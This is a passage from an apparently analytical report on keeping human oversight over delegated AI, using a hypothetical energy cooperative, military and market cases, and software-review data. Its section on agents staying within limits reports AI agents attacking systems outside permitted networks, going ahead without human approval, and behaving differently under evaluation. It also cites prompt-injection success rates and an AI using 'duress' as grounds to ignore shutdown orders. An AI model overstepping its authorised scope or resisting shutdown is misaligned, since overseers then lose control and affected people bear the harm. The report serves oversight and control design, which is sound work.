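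British data on debates give this some support. In *Living on a prayer (motion)*, Vangimalla and West (2022) used the length of debates on statutory instruments to suggest that parliamentarians give more meaningful scrutiny to those they want to debate than to those procedure obliges them to debate. Length is a rough measure of scrutiny, but a councillor will probably also read an item more closely when a neighbour has complained about it than when it is fortieth on a list.

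Alarms fail when the people affected cannot tell that anything has happened. A household that waits two extra days for a repair does not know that the AI moved it down the queue. The AI would have to tell people what it decided about them and what the likely alternative was. Some members complain readily while others never do, and a rival could flood the cooperative with false complaints. An alarm also usually comes after the harm, so irreversible actions still need approval beforehand.

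### 1,400 decisions and ten reviews

Suppose the cooperative's AI flags 1,400 decisions a week as touching on something members care about. The council has 200 minutes to review them. It can study ten for 20 minutes each, or glance at all 1,400 for less than nine seconds each. Suppose it would reject 28, or 2%, if it studied all 1,400.

A random sample of ten will contain a bad decision about once in five weeks. Sampling therefore stops almost no bad decisions, but it does measure how the AI is performing. After 50 weeks the council will have studied 500 decisions and found about ten bad ones, so it can estimate the error rate at 2%, give or take about 1.2 percentage points. It would also notice if the AI suddenly got worse. If the error rate rose to 10%, one weekly sample would have a 65% chance of catching at least one bad decision, and four weeks of samples would have a 98% chance.

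The council finds more bad decisions by looking where errors are likely. Suppose the 100 riskiest decisions include 20 of the bad ones, and members complain about 30 decisions a week, 12 of them bad.

| How the council chooses its ten cases | Bad decisions found in an average week |
|---|---|
| At random from all 1,400 | 0.2 |
| At random from the 100 riskiest | 2 |
| At random from the 30 complaints | 4 |

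Reviewing complaints finds the most bad decisions here, but 16 of the 28 bad decisions draw no complaint. The council might take five cases from the complaints, three from the risky group and two from the whole list. It would then find about 2.6 bad decisions a week, fewer than from complaints alone, but would have some chance of finding problems that neither the members nor the AI's risk scores had picked up.

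Even four out of 28 is a poor result if each review corrects only one decision. The council gains much more when a review leads it to change a policy. Suppose a complaint reveals that the AI treats homes with low electricity use as empty and puts them last in the repair queue. If this causes nine of the 28 bad decisions, correcting the rule prevents nine a week from then on, compared with the four a week that individual vetoes correct.

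Policies also reduce the number of flags. If 1,250 of the 1,400 weekly decisions fall into 25 recurring kinds, the council can spend half its time each week writing a standing rule for one kind, and cover all 25 within six months. If the AI then returns 4% of those 1,250 decisions as exceptions, the council still has 200 to consider each week, made up of 50 exceptions and the 150 decisions that fit no rule. Ten reviews cover 5% of these, compared with 0.7% of the original 1,400.

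Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, make a philosophical case for this approach. Their example is a research leader whose AI handles dozens of messages an hour. She might as well have no assistant if she approves each one, but if she looks only at monthly totals, she will miss a confidential detail sent to a journalist. They propose that she set out her rules, values and conditions for referral beforehand, intervene during the work when those conditions are met, and afterwards inspect what happened and revise her instructions.

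Baum and colleagues also list ways such an arrangement can fail. People may specify the wrong rule, the system may translate it badly or fail to comply with it, and the later inspection may miss the problem. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not test how often each failure happens. For the cooperative, a wrong rule is the most worrying failure, because a careless rule about repairs affects about 50 decisions every week, whereas a careless veto affects one household. The random sample should therefore include some cases that a rule has already settled.

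Approval before action has to fit within the same 200 minutes. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions it examined on its public interface for developers were irreversible. At that rate, the cooperative would have about 11 irreversible decisions a week, slightly more than the full council can study. But nearly half of Anthropic's sample was software work, and a company that digs trenches and signs contracts will probably have a higher share of irreversible actions. The council could split into five panels of three and study 50 cases a week, though fewer people would consider each case and panels may treat similar cases differently.

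### When to review a long piece of work

A plan for a new power line is one item on the council's list, but the AI may work on it for months. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, ask when people should review such work if they can do so only a fixed number of times. In their model, the AI drifts further from what people want with each stage that passes without a review. A review corrects part of the drift, but it takes more effort the later it comes because there is more to read.

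If reviews impose no burden, they should be spaced almost evenly. If later reviews are more burdensome than earlier ones, the gaps between reviews should never shrink as the work goes on, which in practice often means reviewing early and then less often. If the burden rises steeply enough, people should use all their reviews at the start.

For a plan with ten stages and three reviews, the simplest version of the model chooses the gaps to minimise

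Σ [½κdⱼ(dⱼ + 1) + η(3 − j)dⱼ] + ½d₃(d₃ + 1)

where the sum runs over j = 0, 1 and 2. The number of stages before each review is d₀, d₁ and d₂, and d₃ is the number left after the last one. κ is the share of the error that remains after a review, and η is the cost of reading one stage relative to the drift that one stage adds. Suppose a review removes half the error, so κ is 0.5. With free reviews (η = 0), the council should look after stages 3, 6 and 9. With η at 0.6, it should look after stages 1, 4 and 8.

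*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* tested several schedules on two tasks. In one, an AI wrote the related-work sections of 40 scientific papers, each in ten steps with three reviews. Another AI scored the results from 1 to 10.

| Reviews after steps | Average quality | Amount of text to read |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 |
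| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 |

Three reviews were much better than none, whenever they took place. The differences in quality between schedules were too small to distinguish from chance, so the case for early review is that it requires less reading. Three reviews at the start produced most of the improvement with less than a third of the reading that three late ones needed. But the reviewer was an AI model that already had the finished section from the real paper as its guide. A tired councillor who is still working out what she wants from a power line may learn less from a first draft.

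The model leaves out two things that matter to the cooperative. It counts only errors, so it omits the value of people taking part in a choice they care about. It also treats mistakes at every stage as equally serious. In the schedule with reviews after stages 1, 4 and 8, nobody reviews the last two stages. If stage 9 is signing the construction contract, the council needs to approve that stage whatever schedule the formula produces.

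## Delegating defence that must run faster than people can decide

The council has time to review a power line because planning one takes months, but an intruder in the cooperative's control network may cut power to a valley before any councillor answers the phone.

### The time test

A person can veto a defensive action in a particular case only if

d + n + h + r < a

where d is the time it takes to detect the attack, n the time to reach someone and explain the situation, h the time she needs to decide, r the time the response takes, and a the time the attack needs to succeed.

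Suppose an intruder needs 12 minutes to get from an office computer to the controls of a substation. The AI notices after one minute and can cut the connection almost instantly. At night, it takes six minutes to wake and brief the duty officer, and she needs four more to decide. If the AI waits for her, it can cut the connection after 11 minutes, one minute before the intruder reaches the controls. An intruder who needs only ten minutes would get there before she could approve or veto the cut.

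Attackers using AI may be much faster than those a duty rota was designed for. According to Digital Today, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to finish a reverse-engineering task, which involved working out how a program functions. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 12 hours. This was a single task and not a complete attack, but it would be risky to plan a rota around half a day's warning.

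The cooperative can sometimes restore the veto. Separating the office network from the substations might raise a from 12 minutes to two hours. Keeping an officer awake and at her desk lowers n, but covering all 168 hours of the week takes about 4.2 full-time staff, or 210,000 euros a year at 50,000 each. Where neither is enough, people have to decide beforehand by setting standing rules.

### Writing the rules in advance

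A standing rule for defence needs more care than one for repairs, because an opponent will look for ways to exploit it. The table lists standing defence rules for the cooperative.

| Part of the rule | What the council writes | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may protect | Substations, the control network and members' records | An AI that treats market share as something to defend |
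| Order of measures | Block traffic, then isolate computers, then shut down a substation | Expensive reactions to false alarms |
| Limits on force and spending | No action on anyone else's computers; at most 20,000 euros per incident and 60,000 per week | Escalation, and attackers who provoke spending |
| Expiry | A shutdown lapses after four hours unless two duty staff renew it; the whole rule lapses after a year | Emergency powers that become permanent |
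| Choices that always return to people | Starting, widening or ending a conflict | Members finding themselves in a fight they did not choose |

The weekly spending limit is there because a rival that can trigger a 20,000-euro response with a 500-euro false alarm would do so repeatedly. An attacker can also wait out the four-hour shutdown, so when it expires, the substation should restart with its outside connections still blocked.

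Widening a conflict includes acting against a new target, using a new kind of measure or bringing in an ally. The AI may suspend its countermeasures for an hour if the rival does the same, because a pause is easy to reverse, but only people can accept the terms of a settlement.

Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a similar attempt for weapons, a framework that would require human supervision, ways to intervene or stop the system, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The records are especially useful to a group that relies on standing rules, because it can judge those rules only by what happened under them.

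Some military organisations are also moving deliberation earlier. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a Pentagon memo on defences against drones, signed on 28 September 2026, tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and allows time-limited approvals where tests show low or manageable risk. The memo speeds up the approval of equipment but leaves the rules for operating it unchanged. It also requires a signed explanation for every rejected request, which gives unsure officials a reason to approve. The council would do better to ask for written reasons for both approvals and rejections.

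### Ships and missile batteries

Navies have decades of experience with automatic defence. The Phalanx is a ship's gun that can find, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. On 17 May 1987, the frigate USS Stark had its Phalanx on standby when an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the ship, killing 37 sailors. On 25 February 1991, USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in an automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The gun fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri but killed nobody.

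Leaving the decision with people does not guarantee a good one either. Requiring human approval within minutes can add stress and confusion without improving judgement. On 3 July 1988, the crew of USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers showed the aircraft climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

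The US Patriot, a ground-based missile system, was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. A British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, partly because the criteria for that class were too broad. The operators had very little time and accepted the classification. Later that month, the pilot of an American F-16 was warned that a radar had locked on to him. He fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, and destroyed it without injuring anyone. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crew made the launchers ready while the system was in automatic mode, and it fired.

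In 2005, a task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board reported that the Patriot's procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but the skies over Iraq were full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If a system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a threat once in 100,000 sightings, a million sightings produce ten false alarms. If the enemy fires ten missiles in that time, half of all alarms are false. The task force recommended more operator involvement and control.

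A standing rule should therefore include the conditions under which it applies. A battery could fire automatically at ballistic missiles but require approval for anything that might be an aircraft. The cooperative could let its AI shut down substations without approval during a week of known attacks but require approval in a quiet month, when most alarms will be false.

### Rules that only pause

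Stock exchanges have standing rules that stop trading and do nothing else. In the United States, if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic halt of just five seconds in one futures contract gave buyers time to return, and prices soon began to recover.

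The American firm Knight Capital had no such limit on its own orders. On 1 August 2012, faulty software sent millions of unintended orders and cost the firm more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes.

A pause can also make matters worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, and regulators then suspended the rule. Traders who feared being unable to sell later had a reason to sell at once, although there were also other reasons for the market to fall.

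Exchanges can safely pause because they stop everyone at once. The cooperative can't halt the rival attacking it, so if its AI stops work at every alarm, the rival can shut the cooperative down with false alarms.

### Repairs that wait for a person

In cyber-defence, the AI can often isolate a computer in seconds and reconnect it later. Repairing the flaw that let the intruder in means changing software, and a bad change may spread before anyone notices it. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that Pentagon guidance in effect since 8 September 2026 treats AI-written code as unverified. It also reports that the guidance requires people to review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety.

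Human review could easily take longer than the AI needs to write a repair, though how much it delays repairs in practice is unclear. In the final of a US government contest in August 2025, AI systems that found and fixed software flaws took an average of 45 minutes per task. If a reviewer then needs two days, review takes up more than 98% of the total time. A backlog also builds up if the AI writes repairs faster than people can review them.

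Skipping checks is also dangerous. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update meant to improve defence. The update was faulty and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, doing more damage than most attacks. CrowdStrike withdrew it in 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

The cooperative can let the AI isolate a vulnerable computer immediately, have a person review the permanent repair, and then install the repair on a few machines before the rest. This works if the cooperative can manage without the isolated computer during the review. Losing a billing server might cost 300 euros an hour, or 14,400 euros for a two-day review. A computer that controls a substation may be impossible to spare for that long, so the cooperative needs either reviewers on call or a way to run the substation manually in the meantime.

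### What governments keep with people

US policy on autonomous weapons rests on a 2012 Pentagon directive, which defined them as weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", according to FAS. The 2023 version requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in their use, according to the Department of Defense. The directive does not ban any particular weapon, one of the officials responsible for it told Breaking Defense (2023). The people who apply the directive also largely decide what "appropriate" means.

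Other governments use different phrases. The Cove, an Australian army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" for the United Kingdom, "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO, and "meaningful human control" for a group of 42 states. None of these phrases specifies how many seconds an operator must have or what she must know. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds a similar problem with the term "autonomous weapons", which has no agreed meaning.

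American policy was moving towards more delegation in 2026. In April, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new doctrine envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. Currently, a person initiates them. In the terms used for the cooperative, the change would replace approval before action with a stop order. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

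In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command (AP, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The same order gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 directive, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and a memo two months later set near-term deadlines for the command, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

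International talks have produced no binding limits on autonomous weapons. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, decide by consensus, so one country can block a new rule. Their 2021 review conference failed to open treaty negotiations, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel. The next review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a binding agreement. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

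News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference agreed that experts would spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate says "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A state that restrains its own weapons will probably have to do so without a treaty until at least 2028, even though shared limits would make restraint easier.

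Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of governments keeping a fast decision with people. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. The statement includes no means of verification and does not cover AI in the warning systems that inform the decision. A missile can travel between continents in about 30 minutes, so a leader might have only a few minutes to choose. That fits the time test poorly, but a mistaken launch would do so much harm that speed is a bad reason to delegate. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false.

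States with missiles on submarines can also wait to retaliate, because enough of their weapons would survive a first strike. Similarly, the cooperative can survive a late decision if it has tested backups and enough spare parts to rebuild a control room in a day, so fewer of its decisions have to be automatic.

### Value choices inside a defence

The cooperative's council assigned defence to the machine, but defending people involves choices about who bears the harm. International law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). An AI may be able to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill and how much it would weaken the enemy, but deciding how many deaths that advantage justifies is a moral judgement. A person who activates an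 autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, so she makes that judgement about a class of cases without seeing the people in any of them.

An attack might leave the cooperative with two options. Isolating part of the grid would certainly leave 300 homes without power for six hours. Leaving it connected would create a 10% chance that 5,000 homes lose power for six hours. The expected number of homes without power is 300 in the first case and 500 in the second, so an AI that minimises this number will isolate that part of the grid.

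If those homes are always in the upper valley, because it is the easiest part to disconnect, the same people will lose power in every attack. Each response would look reasonable, but together they would amount to a policy the members never chose. The council could add a rule that no valley loses power twice in a row unless lives are at risk. To find such rules before an attack, it can run simulated attacks and show a panel of members which homes would have lost power in each. Drills take time, and people may judge differently when their own heating is off, but the drills at least give members a say in which homes are protected first.

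### Where defence becomes attack

Blocking an intruder's traffic is plainly defensive. Tracing the intruder through other people's computers is less so, and disabling the computer the attack comes from is itself an attack. That computer may belong to a clinic that the intruder has hacked. An AI told only to "stop the attack" could end up disabling the clinic's computer through a series of steps that each seem reasonable, which is why the council's rule limits the AI to the council's own network.

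States and armies often cannot stop at that edge, and the other side may mistake their defensive measures for attacks. If each side answers with 20% more force than it received, the tenth response is about six times as strong as the original blow (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), and at one response a minute this takes ten minutes. Even if both sides try to respond equally, overestimating the harm they suffer by 10% each time makes the tenth response 2.6 times as strong as the original blow.

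If each side answered with 80% of the harm it measured, the exchange would die down despite the same error. Each response would be 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 times the last, and the tenth would have 28% of the original force. But both sides have to follow the rule, because an opponent that ignores it can keep attacking and receive a weaker blow than it deals each time. A limit on total force, after which the AI may only shield and repair until people decide, is safer against misunderstanding, but a determined attacker can exploit that too.

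Pre-emption is even harder to delegate, because an attack may be easiest to stop before it begins. An AI that strikes when it is 80% sure of a coming attack will be wrong one time in five, and each time it will have started the conflict itself. The council keeps the decision to strike first, and accepts that a rival willing to do so will sometimes gain an advantage.

### When people become the target

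Partial delegation gives an enemy a reason to attack the people who set the ends. Christiano's "The Strategy-Stealing Assumption" lists human fragility and persuasion among the ways the assumption could fail. An AI with a fixed goal can carry on if everyone who built it dies, but an AI that gathers flexible influence for people needs them alive and able to think, so that they can decide what the influence is for. A rival could therefore defeat the cooperative by threatening or deceiving its councillors, without beating its AI.

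In Christiano's decoupling scheme, people might partly avoid this by withdrawing to a safe place while their AI systems competed. The cooperative's councillors have to stay in contact with the world because they make decisions all the time. They hear from members, suppliers and the rival, any of whom can pass on a false story. Unlike a persuasive adviser, whoever is behind such a story wants the council to fail.

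Sharing authority among several people makes threats less effective. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of coercing any one person. If a single duty officer can surrender the network, the attacker succeeds one time in ten. If eight of the 15 councillors must agree to surrender it, and the attacker's chances with each are independent, the probability falls to about 3 in 100,000. The chances are rarely independent, though, because something like one convincing forgery could fool the whole council.

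Requiring more signatures creates another weakness. If an order needs 12 of the 15 members to sign, an attacker can block it by silencing four. If each member has a 10% chance of being silenced, the chance of losing at least four is 5.6%. A high threshold suits orders to start or widen a conflict, because the members are usually safe if nothing happens. It is poorly suited to orders to stop a defensive system, because a machine that is doing harm could continue while the attacker keeps a few people from signing.

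Attackers would also like to be able to stop the AI. Trump's June order requires contract clauses to ensure that no commercial entity or adversary can disable or materially modify a national security AI system, according to Mondaq. These clauses protect the defence from sabotage, but they also remove a check that a supplier might have exercised.

The council might tell the AI to disregard orders given under duress. But an AI that judges when its owners are under duress could use that judgement to disregard an order that conflicts with its goals, which again raises Wei Dai's worry about an AI that resists being switched off. A narrower rule would let the AI wait an hour before carrying out an order to surrender or start a new attack, while it contacts the other councillors, but would never let it delay an order to stop. An attacker who coerces someone into giving a stop order would still succeed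 for a while, so the cooperative needs protections that work without the AI, such as locked substations and manual controls.

### Whether AI agents stay within their limits

All these rules depend on the AI obeying them, and several tests in 2026 gave reasons to doubt that it will. In one set of tests, AISI had agents attack simulated networks, and some agents acted outside those networks.

AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new" and considered that reason enough for attention. According to OpenAI, two of the 19 events AISI identified involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models.

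The instructions in that test named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. AISI intended the agents to stay within the simulated networks, but it had also given them live internet access. An agent with a list of permitted targets and a list of forbidden ones may treat anything on neither list as open to interpretation. The council should therefore state that anything it has not permitted is forbidden, and block access to it where possible.

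On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain (software that other people rely on) without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in some independent tests, Astra asked for permission and went ahead without human approval. Socket sells security software, but it attributes this finding to OpenAI's own documentation.

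OpenAI maintains that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that a model may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation. Both results can be true, because a model can behave better in ordinary coding and worse in a simulated cyberattack, but defence is more like the cyberattack.

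None of these tests shows how often a deployed defence system would exceed its limits. Even a low rate would matter. If the cooperative's AI handles 50 incidents a week and oversteps in one out of 1,000, it will overstep an average of 2.6 times a year, and the chance of at least one overstep in a given year is 93%.

People who delegate defence to an AI therefore can't assume that it will keep to its authorised scope in a fight. The cooperative has to enforce the scope from outside, with accounts that cannot spend more than 20,000 euros, passwords that open only its own systems, and a separate system that cuts the AI's connections if it tries to exceed that scope. These barriers will sometimes block a useful defensive action, and an AI that is good at breaking into networks may find a way through them.

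## Estimating the competitive penalty that remains

Barriers around a defence system sometimes block a useful move. The cooperative is also at a disadvantage when it spends a week debating a merger or serves a valley at a loss. A rival that leaves every decision to its AI can avoid all these disadvantages. To judge whether it can keep its reserved choices and still compete, the cooperative needs to know roughly how large the disadvantages are and whether they grow.

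### Four parts of the penalty

The competitive penalty has four parts. Delay is the time the AI spends waiting for people. Attention is the paid time people spend deciding and checking. Forgone options are the profitable moves that the group's chosen ends rule out. Exposure is the added risk of relying on decision-makers whom an enemy can threaten or deceive.

The table compares two cooperatives, one whose people plan and run everything and one that uses partial delegation. The figures are invented and count only costs that the rival avoids.

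| Part of the penalty | People run everything | Partial delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, in a process that takes people 100 days | 99 days | 4.95 days |
| Attention, per year | 7.5 million euros | 350,000 euros |
| Options forgone, per year | 1.2 million euros | 2.4 million euros |
| Exposure, per year | 250,000 euros | 250,000 euros |

Without AI, the cooperative would need 150 planners and dispatchers at 50,000 euros each. With partial delegation it needs none of them, but it still pays 210,000 euros for duty officers, 100,000 for the council's weekly reviews and 40,000 for the drivers' visits. Partial delegation therefore cuts what the cooperative spends on people's attention by about 95%. A choir would save far less, because its members want to do most of the work themselves.

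Delegation does much less to reduce the cost of forgone options, because the group's ends bind whoever carries out the work. Serving remote valleys used to cost the cooperative 1.2 million euros a year, and better planning by the AI cuts this to 900,000. But the AI also makes it possible to earn another 1.5 million by charging each household the most it would pay, which the members forbid because they think it unfair. Refusing to do this cost nothing when people set prices by hand, because they could not have priced this way. As AI improves, the number of profitable options that a group refuses may grow.

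Strictly speaking, this part of the penalty comes from having ends other than winning. An AI that ran the cooperative alone would also spend money on remote valleys if supporting them were one of its ends. Letting the AI choose the ends would save money only if it chose different ones.

To estimate the penalty from exposure, suppose that each year an attacker is one percentage point more likely to trick or coerce the council than to subvert the rival's AI. If a successful attack costs 20 million euros, the extra expected loss is 200,000 euros a year. Protecting the councillors costs another 50,000 a year, and both amounts stay the same if the AI plans the delivery routes.

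The rival's AI can be deceived too. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI will read, such as a web page. Anthropic commissioned a test in which none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three of its models running with its automatic check. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with a similar check, 5.83% succeeded. Anthropic sells one of the products it compared, and OpenAI has since updated its check. Still, a rival whose AI is easy to fool could be more exposed to deception than a council of 15.

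### Five days out of a hundred

Suppose people take 100 days to set up a new delivery district, and five of those days go to choices the cooperative reserves for people, such as which villages to include. An AI does the other 95 days' work a hundred times faster, in 0.95 days, so the cooperative needs 5.95 days in total. The rival's AI also makes the choices, so the rival finishes in one day.

If AI speeds up the work by a factor of s, the cooperative needs 5 + 95/s days and the rival needs 100/s.

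| Speed-up from AI | Cooperative (days) | Rival (days) | Cooperative's time relative to rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.5 | 50 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 10 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 1 | 5.95 |
| 1,000 | 5.095 | 0.1 | 51 |

With a hundredfold speed-up, partial delegation cuts the number of days by which the cooperative lags its rival by 95%, but the cooperative still takes almost six times as long. The gap never exceeds five days, but the ratio keeps growing as the AI gets faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer science, which says that speeding up some steps of a process helps less and less once the remaining steps take most of the time. Even with an infinitely fast AI, the cooperative could work at most 20 times as fast as it did without one.

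The council may be able to shorten the five days without rushing anyone's thinking. If councillors spend four of those days waiting for a meeting, meeting on demand would cut the time for the reserved choices to one day and the time for the whole process to 1.95 days.

The cooperative can also have people decide the next round while the AI executes the current one. It then completes a round every 5 days instead of every 5.95. This gains little because the AI spends most of its time waiting for the next decision. Five panels that each take five days to decide, starting a day apart, would produce one decision a day. The AI can execute each decision in 0.95 days, so the cooperative would complete as many rounds as its rival.

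Panels raise throughput, the number of rounds completed in a given time, but leave response time unchanged. If the rival cuts its prices on Monday morning, the cooperative still needs 5.95 days to choose and carry out a reply, unless a standing rule already covers the case. Panels also work best on separate questions, because each has to decide without knowing what the other four will conclude. One panel could pick a depot site while another was voting to leave the valley.

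### Gaps that grow and losses that happen once

Attention, options forgone and exposure together cost the cooperative 3 million euros a year under partial delegation. Suppose it and its rival each start with assets of 100 million euros and earn 30% a year before these costs. The rival grows by 30% and the cooperative by 27%. If the gap persists, the cooperative's share of their combined assets after t years is

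1 / (1 + (1.30/1.27)ᵗ)

which is 44% after 10 years and 24% after 50. If better design cut the gap from 3 percentage points to 0.3, the cooperative would still have 47% after 50 years.

This calculation assumes that the costs grow in proportion to the assets. The cost of forgone options may, because a larger cooperative has more remote members to serve and more unfair prices to refuse. The council's pay need not grow, and a fixed cost of 350,000 euros matters less each year as the assets grow. A promise to spend a fixed fraction of profits on remote villages, however, matters as much after 50 years as after one.

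The cooperative can also fall behind a rival without becoming poor. At 27% a year, it would be about 155,000 times its original size after 50 years, if growth that fast could last that long. Members who want warm homes and reliable deliveries might not mind a rival three times as large, unless the two were bidding for the same land or the rival could use its size to attack them.

A one-time loss can be large without growing. Suppose people control 99% of resources and a rival AI controls 1%. People spend 90% of their share on things they want now and invest 10% in future influence, while the rival invests everything. People have then invested 9.9% of all resources and the rival 1%, so the rival ends up with about 9% of future influence. If both sides grow at the same rate afterwards, its share stays at 9%.

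Over 50 years, that one-time loss is bigger than the loss from a growth gap. If people had started with their full 99% but grown at 27% a year against the rival's 30%, the rival would have held only 3% after 50 years. But the effect of the gap accumulates, and after about 99 years it exceeds the one-time loss. In his discussion of strategy-stealing, Christiano thought that people who cared less about the long term would give unaligned AI a one-time advantage of this kind, without changing the basic dynamics. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the future's potential value.

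### Races and open deadlines

A delay of five days does no harm if the deadline is a month away. Suppose 100 delivery contracts come up in a year. Five close within a day, too soon for either side to bid. Another 15 close between one and six days after opening, when only the rival can bid, and 80 stay open long enough for both. If they split those 80 evenly, the cooperative wins 40 contracts and the rival 55. The cooperative can estimate this part of its penalty by counting how many opportunities in its own market close between the rival's response time and its own.

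The penalty also depends on how strongly a contest rewards a small lead. Economists often model this with a formula in which a competitor whose offer is q times as good as its rival's wins a share of

qᵏ / (qᵏ + 1)

where k measures how sharply the contest favours the better offer. Suppose the cooperative's offer is 90% as good as the rival's. If k is 1, the market rewards them in proportion and the cooperative gets 47%. If k is 10, it gets 26%. As k becomes very large, the better offer takes everything.

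Customers choosing an electricity supplier are probably closer to the proportional case, since some value a familiar driver and others never compare prices. If the only suitable depot site goes to the first buyer, the cooperative will lose the race for it.

Average growth rates are a poor guide when one race can decide all later ones, for example if the winner gains control of the regional grid. If there is a 2% chance of such a race each year, the chance of avoiding one for 50 years is 36%. The cooperative should therefore look for such races separately. It might prepare standing rules for them or try to change how they are run, even if it can easily tolerate its penalty in an ordinary year.

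### Evidence from software development

The best measurements so far come from software companies, which often count pull requests (proposed changes to a program that others can review before they become part of the main version).

Anthropic reports that business customers who let an automatic check approve individual commands complete about 25% more pull requests than those who approve commands themselves. If the setting caused the whole difference, manual approval reduced its users' output by a fifth. But customers chose the setting, so those who switched may already have been more productive. Most of the approvals were probably for routine commands, which the cooperative would delegate anyway, so partial delegation would avoid most of any loss.

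*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set out to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. The main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, a 46% increase, because it compares developers with colleagues in the same month and so excludes changes that affected everyone.

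The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much keeping the old standard would have limited growth. If the company had carried out the same number of reviews with comments but kept commenting on 39% of pull requests, its volume could have grown to only about 1.7 times the earlier level instead of 3.1. In effect, it avoided much of the attention penalty by commenting on a smaller share of pull requests.

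That may have been sensible, since most code review exists to catch mistakes. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues could not, however, rule out hidden defects or code that will be harder to maintain. For a choice with process value, handing the review to a machine would give up what people wanted to keep. The study also covers only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and paid for unlimited use, and its developers chose when to adopt the tools.

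*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports less dramatic results from a broader sample of 224 organisations, including leading AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and this rate hardly changed from early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of pull request, which suggests that people were still reviewing code, but less closely.

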